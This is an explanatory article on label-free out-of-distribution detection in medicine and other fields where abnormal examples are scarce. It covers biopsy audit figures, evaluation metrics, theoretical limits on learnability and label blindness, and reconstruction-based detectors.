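# Label-free out-of-distribution detection where abnormal examples are scarce: medicine and other sensitive domains

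## What label-free detection is, and why abnormal examples are scarce

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. A label-free detector attempts this after training only on ordinary data, without class labels or examples of what it should catch. Hospitals, banks, network operators and manufacturers are interested in such detectors because they have plenty of ordinary data but very few examples of the tumours, frauds, intrusions or defects they most want to find.

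Shenoy, James and colleagues (2025), in *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, estimate that software able to recognise only normal tissue and coeliac disease (an immune reaction to gluten that inflames the gut) could cut pathologists' work by up to 80% on biopsies of the duodenum, the first stretch of the small intestine. If a hospital installs such a classifier and a biopsy contains a lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, the classifier still has to label it as either normal or coeliac disease. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, describe a model in this position as "forced to assign one of the predefined labels".

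The output may also look confident. A typical classifier ends with a softmax step, which turns raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the lymphoma gets a raw score of 1.2 for coeliac disease and −1.0 for normal tissue, the result is 90% coeliac and 10% normal. Raw scores of 11.2 and 9.0 would give the same percentages, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the percentages whether the tissue resembles either class.

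Low confidence does sometimes reveal such a case. *Generalising uncertainty improves accuracy and safety of deep learning analytics* (2023) reported that cancer classifiers were, on average, less certain about cancer types missing from their training data. Every model tested had exceptions, including whole cancer types for which uncertainty stayed low even though no correct answer was available. A separate detector is meant to catch the cases that uncertainty misses.

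### How an input can differ

In-distribution (ID) data are the kind of data a system was built for. For the two-answer classifier, these are duodenal biopsies that are either normal or coeliac and that the laboratory has stained and scanned in the usual way. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from these in a way that matters for the task. The definition includes that condition because no two biopsies are identical and some differences are harmless.

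A semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, such as a lymphoma. Shenoy and colleagues counted six lymphomas at their hospital in 18 months. A covariate shift is a change in how the image shows it, such as a new scanner or a different stain, and it can have a large effect even when the diseases stay the same. In a 2020 experiment, *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* deliberately trained models on slides from only one centre to separate follicular lymphoma from a harmless swelling of the lymph node. On that centre's own slides, the models ranked every lymphoma above every harmless case. On slides from other centres, the chance that a random lymphoma ranked above a random harmless case was only 63% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

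Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, add a third category for medicine, contextual shift, in which the input comes from the wrong imaging method or shows the wrong part of the body. Their example is a chest CT slice fed to a chest X-ray classifier. Any prediction on such an input is meaningless, whereas a classifier may still get a blurry X-ray right.

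Researchers also grade outliers by distance. Far OOD inputs differ grossly from the training data and near OOD inputs differ slightly. Kahya and colleagues built a whole ladder of this sort around a classifier for the two commonest lung cancers:

- very far: slides with a different kind of stain, which look different at a glance
- far: tumours of the brain, skin or uterus
- near: cancers of the breast, colon or pancreas, which form glands much as one of the two lung cancers does
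- very near: other conditions of the lung itself, including rare lung cancers

These levels depend on the task, and no agreed boundary separates them. In adjacent OOD, a special case, outliers overlap heavily with the training data and differ only in the feature that defines the label. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) presents a test based on this case.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

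Almost every detector works in two steps. It first computes an anomaly score s(x) for the input x, where a higher score means less like the training data. It then compares the score with a threshold τ and flags the input if s(x) > τ. With a threshold of 0.7, a biopsy scoring 0.9 goes to a pathologist and a biopsy scoring 0.4 passes. (Some authors turn the scale round. Kahya and colleagues flag low scores, which changes nothing of substance.)

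In the lymphoma experiment, the researchers ran each slide through the model repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the network, and used the variance of the predictions as the score. With a threshold of 0.03, they rejected at most 10% of predictions on the home centre's slides and more than half on slides from elsewhere.

AUROC measures how well the scores rank outliers above normal cases, without fixing any threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal case. Suppose three normal biopsies score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two lymphomas score 0.5 and 0.9. The lymphoma scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one lymphoma and one normal biopsy, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

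FPR95 is an error rate measured at one fixed threshold. Kahya and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and report the share of outliers that are also accepted. If 95 of 100 ordinary biopsies and 8 of 20 lymphomas are accepted, FPR95 is 40%. Other authors set the threshold to flag 95% of outliers, here 19 of the 20 lymphomas, and report the share of ordinary biopsies flagged by mistake. The two numbers can differ considerably for the same detector, so an FPR95 is hard to interpret unless its convention is stated.

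A method can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. Among many methods, Kahya and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of each training class, allowing for how widely the features normally spread. When the lung classifier was given pancreatic cancers, this method reached an AUROC of 91.08% but an FPR95 of 51.08%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the lung slides, 284 of the 556 pancreatic slides would have passed as lung cancer. AUROC counts every pair of lung and pancreatic slides equally, including the many easy ones, but a hospital has to choose a single threshold.

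### What the training data can lack

A detector's training set may lack class labels for the ordinary data, such as a note on each biopsy that it is normal or coeliac. It may also lack examples of outliers. The literature often conflates these two gaps, but a team can have class labels without outliers, or the reverse. Any outliers it has may be real anomalies or stand-ins.

| Regime | Class labels on ordinary data | Outliers in training | What this would mean for duodenal biopsies | Names in use |
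|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | None | One undivided pile of ordinary biopsies | Label-free, one-class, "unsupervised", "semi-supervised" |
| Class labels only | Yes | None | The same pile, each biopsy marked normal or coeliac | OOD detection, open-set recognition |
| Auxiliary outliers | Optional | Stand-ins that are easy to obtain | Ordinary biopsies plus slides of kidney or prostate | Outlier exposure |
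| A few real anomalies | Optional | A small, incomplete set | Ordinary biopsies plus the six lymphomas on file | "Semi-supervised", "weakly supervised" |

Outlier exposure, in the third row, means training a detector to separate normal data from the stand-ins in the hope that it will also catch real anomalies. The name is sometimes used for the fourth row as well. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) applies the name to a setting like its own, where the training outliers were photographs of real, rare skin conditions. The test outliers were other rare conditions that were not in the training set.

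Papers use "semi-supervised" inconsistently. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, call training on normal images alone "unsupervised", since nobody has annotated any abnormality. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, object to that usage and call the same thing "semi-supervised", because somebody has labelled the data as normal. *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* uses "unsupervised/semi-supervised". Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, reserve "semi-supervised" for training that includes a few real anomalies. A reader who sees the word in an abstract therefore has to check the training set to find out whether the detector had examples of disease to learn from.

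Normal-only training doesn't require diagnoses, but Pang and colleagues have a point that it relies on a hidden label, because someone must still certify that the data are normal. This is hard to do reliably. Shenoy and colleagues cite a study in which 17 pathologists from Britain and Norway sorted duodenal biopsies into normal, coeliac and indeterminate. Any two of them disagreed 20% of the time. Written reports are also imperfect evidence that a biopsy is normal. In the Cambridge audit, 227 reports described only a raised number of lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) in the gut lining, without naming a disease. When the auditors checked the patients' blood tests and records, they found that 33 of the 227 had coeliac disease.

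The alternative is to skip certification and train on all incoming data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this difference to separate novelty detection, which starts from a clean training set, from anomaly detection, which starts from unfiltered data that may contain anomalies. Most authors treat the two terms as synonyms. Anomaly detection in this sense relies on anomalies being rare. If they make up well under 1% of the data, an algorithm can try to find and discount them during training. However, a lymphoma left in the training set may cause the model to score later lymphomas as slightly more normal.

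"Normal" examples can include disease. Dippel and colleagues counted common diseases as normal because they wanted to detect uncommon ones. Someone has to decide what counts as normal for the task before training starts.

### Why abnormal examples are scarce

The most obvious cause of the scarcity is that abnormalities are rare. Shenoy and colleagues reviewed the reports on all 6,245 duodenal biopsies that Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge received between January 2018 and June 2019. Pathologists had judged 4,606 (73.76%) normal. Another 552 (8.84%) fell within the spectrum of coeliac disease, and 404 showed non-specific inflammation. Only 40 (0.64%) showed dysplasia (precancerous change) or cancer: 28 carcinomas, six lymphomas, four neuroendocrine tumours and two cases of flat dysplasia. The audit separately lists 116 adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Including them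 would raise the share to about 2.5%.

Roy and colleagues required at least 100 cases of a skin condition before they would train a classifier to recognise it. At six duodenal lymphomas in 18 months, or four a year, a hospital the size of Addenbrooke's would need about 25 years to collect that many, and it would probably change its scanners more than once in that time.

Rarity also means that most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it rarely makes mistakes. A detector that caught all 40 cases of dysplasia or cancer and wrongly flagged only 5% of everything else would raise about 310 false alarms over the 18 months, so roughly one flag in nine would be right. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a public competition to find early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of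 the gullet that slightly raises the risk of cancer. The entries were scored at a ratio of 100 harmless images to one with early cancer. Several entries ranked the images well, but for most of them the share of correct flags remained low.

Scarcity is a matter of degree. The competition's training set held 2,937 harmless images and 158 with early cancer or precancerous change, gathered at two Dutch centres. A consortium of 12 centres supplied 3,232 abnormal images for the hidden test set, so even a rare condition can yield thousands of images if enough hospitals collect them for long enough. All 11 teams that reached the final phase trained ordinary supervised classifiers on the abnormal examples they had, and none tried anomaly detection. The organisers regard this as a missed opportunity. It may be one, but the choice also suggests that few engineers will leave real abnormal examples unused,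 even when they have only 158.

The variety of abnormal cases is harder to overcome than their rarity, because collecting many examples of one disease helps little with another. In the tele-dermatology data that Roy and colleagues used, 26 common conditions made up around 80% of cases. Another 199 conditions shared the rest, some with a single case each. In the gut biopsies that Dippel and colleagues studied, ten common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 diseases shared the rest. In the Cambridge audit, seven diagnoses occurred only once. Pang and colleagues make the same point about surveillance video, where a robbery and a traffic accident are both anomalies but look nothing alike.

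Labeling abnormal examples also takes expert time. *S-Chain* (2025), a dataset of brain images with written medical reasoning, estimates that three doctors would need 600 hours to annotate 12,000 images, or about three minutes an image if that figure is their combined time. Outlining anatomy in three dimensions takes far longer. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) sets annotation standards that call for 30 to 60 minutes of a trained radiologist's time for each organ in one CT scan, so a scan with ten relevant organs could take a working day. Neither figure is specific to rare disease, but both are relevant to it because marking a lesion takes this kind of detailed work, while passing a scan as normal usually does not.

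Privacy limits what hospitals can pool. Shenoy and colleagues could not release their dataset because the audit was anonymised, so other teams have to find their own cases to replace its six lymphomas. Anonymisation can also alter the data that hospitals do release. Jaspers and colleagues report that removing patients' identities left compression artefacts in some of the competition's training images but in none of the test images. A detector trained on these images may learn the artefacts as part of what ordinary images look like.

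Some anomalies are scarce because they do not exist yet. Pang and colleagues point out that new frauds and network intrusions stay unknown until they happen, and Liu and colleagues say much the same of newly emerging patterns of disease. This cause of scarcity cannot be quantified, and money cannot fix it. More hospitals, more annotators and better data-sharing agreements would ease the other shortages, but they cannot supply examples of attacks that have not happened. The case for detectors that need no examples of anomalies is strongest here, and weaker where anomalies are merely expensive to collect.

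### Finding disease and guarding another model

Detectors are used for two different tasks. One is to find disease by learning what healthy tissue looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. The other is to flag inputs that another model cannot handle. Hong and colleagues note that some papers call both tasks "out-of-distribution detection", but they consider the difference large enough to leave disease-finding out of their survey.

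The two kinds of detector would have different targets in the Cambridge data. A detector that looks for any departure from normal would have 1,520 targets among the 6,245 biopsies, or 1,639 if we include the 119 from treated coeliac patients whose gut had healed completely. A guard for the two-answer classifier should flag only the 1,087 biopsies that are neither normal nor coeliac, because the classifier can deal with coeliac disease. Flagging a biopsy with active coeliac disease is therefore correct for the first detector but a false alarm for the second.

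Hong and colleagues find that the Mahalanobis distance repeatedly performs well on images of the wrong type or body part and poorly on new diseases. One benchmark they review, which covered chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and lymph-node slides, found it effective at detecting every kind of shift except unfamiliar disease. The results of Kahya and colleagues fit this pattern. The method reached an AUROC of 94.88% on brain tumours given to the lung classifier. In a second test, which used a different set of lung cancers as the ID data, it reached only 79.68% on rare lung cancers and between 72% and 75% on non-cancerous lung conditions. A laboratory might reasonably use the method to keep misfiled brain slides away from its lung software, but it looks like a poor choice if the laboratory also needs to detect rare lung cancers.

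Disease detectors and guards should treat covariate shift differently. A detector that looks for disease should ignore a change of scanner, but whether a guard should reject the affected slides depends on how well the model it protects handles them. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) argues against rejecting every slide with a covariate shift, because a good classifier should handle slides from other laboratories. It recommends that the guard reject only those the classifier gets wrong. In the lymphoma experiment, the classifiers had largely failed on other centres' slides, so rejecting more than half of those predictions was sensible. If the classifiers had performed well, the same rejections would have sent many correctly diagnosed slides back to the pathologists.

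## Theory: what can be detected without labels

A detector trained only on normal data needs a rule for what counts as unusual. A common rule is to treat points as anomalies if they lie where normal data are sparse. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows that using this rule implicitly involves an assumption about where anomalies lie.

### Sparse compared with what

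Write q(x) for the density of normal data at an input x, meaning how thickly normal examples cluster around x. The detector has to estimate q from its training set. Steinwart and colleagues compare q with a second density r(x), the reference distribution, which the designer chooses. The detector flags x when

q(x) / r(x) ≤ ρ

where ρ is a threshold. The inputs whose ratio is above ρ form a density level set. If r is uniform, meaning that it covers all possible inputs evenly, then it has the same value everywhere and the rule simply flags inputs with a low q.

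Ordinary classification leads to the same rule. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell normal examples from random draws from r, with ρ draws for each normal example. Around the input x, a fraction q(x) / (q(x) + ρ·r(x)) of the points are normal. This is more than half exactly when q(x) / r(x) is more than ρ, so the best possible classifier accepts the level set and rejects everything else. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that as a classifier's error approaches the minimum, the region it accepts approaches the true level set. Looking for low density is therefore equivalent to training a classifier to tell normal examples from artificial outliers spread evenly over the input space.

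The choice of reference can change the result completely. Suppose a laboratory measures how densely cells are packed in 100 normal biopsies, divides the scale into four equal bands and sets ρ = 0.4, which gives 40 reference points for the 100 biopsies. The classifier accepts any band that contains more normal biopsies than reference points.

| Cell density | Normal biopsies | Uniform reference | Result | Chosen stand-ins | Result |
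|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 10 | Accept | 4 | Accept |
| Medium | 30 | 10 | Accept | 22 | Accept |
| High | 8 | 10 | Flag | 13 | Flag |
| Very high | 2 | 10 | Flag | 1 | Accept |

A lymphoma packed with cells would fall in the top band. The uniform reference flags it, but the stand-ins miss it because hardly any of them are in that band. Better stand-ins could easily outperform the uniform reference. If a(x) is the density of the real anomalies, then a(x) / q(x) is the best possible anomaly score, because no other score detects more anomalies at the same false-alarm rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). Outlier exposure replaces the uniform r with the density of the auxiliary outliers, so in theory its success depends on how closely r(x) / q(x) ranks inputs in the same order as a(x) / q(x).

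Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume a uniform reference distribution. That may be reasonable for a few laboratory measurements. But an image drawn at random from a uniform distribution looks like static, and no tissue slide does, so a classifier trained to separate normal slides from a practical number of such draws could learn to accept every slide, including those that show lymphoma.

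Under the classification view, the laboratory can also compare detectors without any anomalies. It can count how many held-out normal biopsies each detector rejects and calculate how much of the reference distribution each accepts. These measurements show how well a detector separates normal biopsies from the reference, but they are little evidence of how well it detects lymphomas unless the reference resembles them.

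### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a density-based detector can fail even with unlimited data and a perfect model of q, because density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Better estimates of q, which are hard to obtain for images, may therefore not fix the detector's failures.

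Suppose the nuclei of normal cells have diameters spread evenly between 5 and 15 micrometres. Every diameter in that range has the same density, so no nucleus looks more unusual than another. Now suppose the laboratory records the square of the diameter, which is proportional to the area. Diameters from 5 to 6 cover 11 units on the new scale (25 to 36), while diameters from 14 to 15 cover 29 (196 to 225). The large nuclei are now spread more thinly, and the density at 15 micrometres is a third of the density at 5. A density-based detector would flag the largest nuclei first, although the cells and the information recorded about them are the same.

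In general, if a reversible function f turns x into f(x), the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by |f′(x)|, the local amount of stretching. With several measurements, the divisor is the local change in volume (the Jacobian determinant). Le Lan and Dinh used this formula to prove three results under mild conditions:

- Some reversible transformation makes the distribution uniform, so that every input gets the same score.
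- Another can give the inputs almost any densities one likes, including densities that reverse the original ranking.
- With two or more measurements, a transformation can leave the overall distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of a chosen normal case and a chosen outlier.

The third result is the most troubling for neural networks. Engineers often train networks to turn data into a standard bell-shaped distribution, hoping that outliers will end up in its tails. The proof shows that they may not, even when the transformed data has the right overall shape.

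Few people would deliberately apply these mathematical constructions, but cameras and image-processing software also transform data, usually without anyone considering the effect on anomaly detection. In an example from Le Lan and Dinh, most pixels are shades of black, a few are white and even fewer are one particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a density-based detector would flag only the grey ones, because the white pixels occupy a thousandth of the colour space that the black ones do and so have about the same density.

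The argument assumes that normal data have some density everywhere. If outliers lie where normal data never occur, a perfect model gives them a density of zero, which stays zero under any change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge concurrent work that assumes outliers do lie in such regions and attributes detection failures to poor density estimation instead. The better explanation probably depends on the outliers. A photograph of a cat has essentially no chance of being a normal pathology slide, so a pathology system's failure to flag it suggests a poor density estimate. A subtle lymphoma may fall well within the range of normal tissue, where the choice of coordinates matters.

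The ratio q(x) / r(x) doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates if r describes a definite population of outliers, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same amount, which cancels. Choosing a uniform r doesn't remove the dependence, because a distribution that is uniform in diameter isn't uniform in area. Le Lan and Dinh consider ratios more promising for this reason, but note that ratios require an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

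### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether any algorithm that trains only on ID data could do without the guess. Their framework allows the ID data to have class labels, so their impossibility results also apply to detectors that use those labels. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

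They measure a detector's error as

R = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out

where R_in is its error on ID inputs, R_out is its error on outliers and α is the share of outliers among the inputs it meets in use. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as one likes to the best rule available to it as the training set grows. It must do so for every combination of ID data and outliers under consideration, and for every α.

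If normal and abnormal data can occur in any combination and proportion, no algorithm can always learn the best detection rule from normal examples alone. This holds for any model that can both accept and reject inputs. Suppose that 20% of normal biopsies and 20% of lymphomas look exactly alike, and that the rest are easy to tell apart. If 1% of biopsies are lymphomas, accepting the ambiguous ones gives an error rate of 0.2%, and flagging them gives 19.8%. If 99% are lymphomas, the error rates are reversed. A training set of normal biopsies is the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't learn from it which rule to use.

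This standard is stricter than a hospital needs, since doctors already know that lymphomas are rare. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fix α, the proportion of OOD examples, in advance and note that detection can then sometimes be learnable even when the normal and OOD distributions overlap.

Knowing α does not remove every difficulty. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to AUROC, which does not depend on α, and found similar limits. Suppose one lymphoma resembles normal biopsies with many lymphocytes and another resembles normal biopsies with few. The best ranking for detecting the first gives high anomaly scores to biopsies with many lymphocytes, while the best ranking for the second gives them to biopsies with few, and normal data cannot show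 which lymphoma will appear.

Even when normal and abnormal data do not overlap at all, detection is not guaranteed, because a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples and an outlier could fall into any of them. For detectors built on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that learning is possible in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^24,082 possible versions, so the guarantee has little practical value.

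Garov and Chaudhuri showed that non-overlap is still not enough to make detection possible even with no restriction on the model, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They then looked for extra assumptions that would be enough. They distinguished uniform learning, where one can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough, from non-uniform learning, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but no one can calculate that number in advance.

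| What one assumes about ID data and outliers | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes; a limit on examples exists if the ID region has a bounded size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes; a limit on examples exists if the ID region has a bounded size |
| They do not overlap, and the ID data have a density over a region without dents or holes | Yes, but without a limit on examples, even if the region has a bounded size |

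Their basic algorithm accepts an input only if it could not be an outlier in any situation consistent with the training data. Under the fixed-distance assumption, this means accepting every input within that distance of a training example. Fang and colleagues (2024) likewise find that a nearest-neighbour detector works for far OOD inputs, given enough data and some technical conditions.

The fixed-distance assumption is plausible for a brain slide sent to a gut laboratory. It is much less plausible for a rare disease that looks like a common one, and a laboratory can't check it for diseases it has never encountered. Fang and colleagues leave near OOD an open question. They also conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. That seems to me a correct reading of the theorems, but it doesn't settle how well particular algorithms do on ordinary problems. Garov and Chaudhuri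 suggest that real data and benchmarks may have more convenient properties than the worst cases in the proofs.

### The label blindness theorem

The distance a network measures between two images depends on the features it uses, and training determines which features it keeps. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, Hong Yang, Qi Yu and Travis Desell argue in four steps that, under certain conditions, a network trained without labels discards exactly the features that a detector needs.

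1. **The surrogate task.** Without labels, a network has to train on a substitute task made from the data, such as matching two altered copies of one image. Suppose each input x has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the surrogate task depends only on x₁.
2. **The minimal sufficient representation.** The network turns x into a representation z. The representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information in x that the task requires, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. The theorem assumes that training finds such a z by minimising I(x; z) − β·I(z; y₁). Here y₁ is the correct answer to the surrogate task, I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) and β sets how much the task counts relative to compression.
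3. **Independence.** Every sufficient representation scores equally well on the task, so the smallest one wins. Storing anything about x₂ would make z larger without improving the task, so I(x₂; z) = 0.
4. **The choice of ID classes.** Suppose the classes depend only on x₂. Selecting some of them as ID data does not change the distribution of x₁, so it gives the network no new reason to store x₂. A detector that uses z then has no information with which to separate the selected classes from the others.

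For example, suppose the training images show circles and squares, half of them red and half blue, with colour independent of shape. The surrogate task is to recognise the shape. Storing the shape takes one bit and storing both shape and colour takes two. Both options solve the task equally well, so the loss is 1 − β for shape alone and 2 − β for both, and the network keeps only the shape. If the outliers are green circles and squares, a green circle gets the same representation as a red one and therefore the same anomaly score. The AUROC is then 50%, whatever scoring rule the detector uses. A triangle might well be detected.

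SimCLR, a widely used self-supervised method, trains a network to match altered copies of an image, and the alterations usually include random changes of colour. Training therefore rewards the network for ignoring colour. This could be helpful if colour varies only with the laboratory's stain, but harmful if colour distinguishes a disease.

The fourth step has a gap. The training loss constrains how the network responds to red and blue, but not to green, which never occurs in training. A network could ignore the difference between red and blue and still react to green. The theorem's conclusion about new classes therefore depends on the assumption that the network treats unfamiliar values of x₂ like familiar ones. That may often be true, but it needs to be tested experimentally.

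Real features are seldom completely independent, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover the approximate case. It gives a minimum for P(e), the chance of naming the wrong label:

H_b(e) + P(e)·log(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(x; y)

|Y| is the number of labels, H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the input, and H_b(e) is the uncertainty about whether an error occurs. I(x; y) is the information that the predictor's input, here the representation, contains about the label. With four equally likely labels, H(y) is 2 bits. If the representation contains no information about the label, the error rate is at least 75%, the same as for random guessing. With 0.1 bits of information, the minimum error rate falls to about 58%, and with 1 bit it falls to about 19%.

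A representation with almost no label information cannot be reliable, but this guarantee of failure weakens quickly as the representation gains label information. The inequality also applies to predicting labels, not ranking outliers, so it does not translate directly into an AUROC.

### The adjacent OOD experiments

To test for label blindness, Yang and colleagues took datasets with many similar classes, removed a random 25% of the classes from training and used them as outliers. The datasets contained faces with seven expressions, cars of 196 models and dishes from 101 categories. In the face dataset, an outlier could be a face similar to those in training but with an expression left out of training. They repeated each experiment three times.

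The supervised baseline was a classifier trained on the remaining labels, with low softmax confidence as the anomaly score. The label-free methods included SimCLR with the Mahalanobis distance, a network trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated, and a diffusion model that filled in hidden patches of an image. CLIPN, a "zero-shot" detector, was pretrained on captioned images and needed no training on the ID data. The table gives average AUROCs as percentages.

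| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR with Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation with Mahalanobis distance | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, perceptual distance | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, softmax score | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

Most of the label-free results are close to chance. SimCLR on food is an exception, which suggests that its training retained some information relevant to the labels. When the outliers were far OOD inputs (general photographs of animals and vehicles), SimCLR with a nearest-neighbour score reached AUROCs between 98.1% and 99.8% on the same three datasets. A benchmark with only far outliers would not have revealed the weakness.

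CLIPN's results depended on the subject. Its pretraining captions often named the make and model of a car or the name of a dish, and its best scores on the car and food datasets beat those of the supervised classifier. Captions containing the word "angry" often belonged to pictures without a human face, such as one of an angry fist, and CLIPN scored between 44.2% and 58.7% on facial expressions. CLIPN is label-free only in the sense that the user supplies no labelled images, since the captions contain much of the same information as labels. A hospital considering such a model would want to know whether the pretraining data described the relevant diseases.

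The supervised classifier was also weak, with an FPR95 of 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food. Depending on which class counts as positive, it either misses more than four in five outliers or raises false alarms on more than four in five ordinary images. The experiments support the claim that labels help with adjacent outliers, but not that labels make a detector safe.

The supervised classifier's advantage was smaller in a further test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten quite different classes, where it reached 85.3% against SimCLR's 77.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to classes that look less alike and to features that suit SimCLR better. All these tests favour the supervised classifier because they define outliers by the same kind of label it trains on.

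### How far the theorem reaches

Yang and colleagues accept the use of label-free detectors in several cases. One is when confusing classes does no harm. If a system only has to report whether any disease is present, it can acceptably mistake a new disease for a known one. Another is when adjacent outliers are very unlikely, as with a collection of Second World War aircraft, to which nobody can add a new model. They also accept these detectors when the surrogate task depends on the same features as the labels.

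The first exception covers only systems whose training data already include diseases. The theorem still applies to a detector trained only on healthy tissue, which has to separate healthy from diseased tissue. Such a detector will miss a disease that changes only features the surrogate task ignores. If a disease changes the tissue in many ways, as tumours often do, the theorem gives no particular reason to expect failure.

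How far the theorem applies also depends largely on whether networks compress their inputs as much as it assumes. Yang and colleagues regard the assumption as generally applicable to deep networks. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), which builds on the same kind of argument, acknowledges that full compression may not occur in practice and uses Fano's inequality for that case. SimCLR's results on food and CIFAR-10 also suggest partial compression. Strict label blindness is probably best understood as a limiting case that real networks approach to varying degrees.

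*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares features learned with and without labels, and does not assume minimal compression. It represents the training data as a graph in which every image and every altered copy of an image is a point. Without labels, the link between two points is strong if they are likely to be copies of the same original. Labels add links between images of the same class. The graph's leading eigenvectors, which describe its main patterns, serve as the features.

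They find that labels help most when outliers are close to the ID data and when the ID images have few links to each other without labels. The benefit also depends on how strongly each ID image is connected to labelled images from other classes. In their example, the ID data are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. Labels should help considerably in detecting a third breed, the Scottish Fold, but less in detecting a dog, which already looks different. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, labels improved AUROC by 12.3% for near outliers and 6.06% for far ones.

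This conclusion is more moderate than label blindness and fits the adjacent OOD results reasonably well. However, Du and colleagues measure success by how well a linear classifier could separate ID data from outliers using the learned features, and fitting that classifier requires examples of both. Their theory therefore describes whether the features contain the necessary information, which a detector trained without outliers may fail to use.

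Training with labels can also cause a classifier to miss some out-of-distribution inputs. *Domain Feature Collapse* applies the compression argument to supervised classifiers trained on a single domain, meaning one general kind of data. For example, a classifier doesn't need to encode that tissue comes from the duodenum to separate normal from coeliac biopsies, because this is true of every training slide. Under full compression, it would discard the features that could reveal a slide from another organ.

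*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a related objection to detectors that rely on a classifier's features or confidence. They test whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction, not whether it comes from a different distribution. An outlier can produce ordinary features and a confident prediction, and more in-distribution data will not correct that error. The paper adds that only a few feature dimensions help detect outliers, and that a model typically cannot identify them without out-of-distribution data.

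## Experiments with detectors that model or reconstruct normal images

One way to avoid relying on a classifier's features is to model the normal images themselves. The model can give each image x a probability density p(x), so that the detector flags images with a low density. Alternatively, the model can try to rebuild the image, and the detector measures how much the rebuilt version x̂ differs from the original. The two basic anomaly scores are

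s(x) = −log p(x)  and  s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

where the second adds up the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Reconstruction has the practical advantage of showing where the two images differ. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used it to locate the anomalies that had made a liver-outlining model fail.

### Autoencoders and GANs

In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network turns the list back into an image. Engineers train both networks on normal images to minimize the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original image and the decoder's output. At test time, the detector computes this error for a new image. Engineers hope that a decoder trained only on healthy tissue will replace a tumour with something like healthy tissue, which would make the tumour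 stand out in the error.

Training doesn't guarantee that the network will reconstruct tumours poorly. The network is trained to copy images accurately, and if it copies healthy tissue well, it may also copy the tumour. Liu and colleagues call this the identity mapping problem and note that it gets worse as models get larger. Averaging the error over the whole image can also easily hide small lesions. If healthy pixels have a mean squared error of 0.01, tumour pixels have 0.04 and the tumour covers 2% of the image, the overall error is 0.0106, only 6% higher than for a healthy image. Healthy patients could easily differ by more than that.

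A shorter list makes copying harder, but if it is too short, the decoder blurs healthy tissue as well. Another remedy is to corrupt the input during training and make the network restore the clean image. Liu and colleagues report that coarse noise works better than noise in individual pixels. Some teams instead hide most of the image, so the network has to infer the missing parts from their surroundings.

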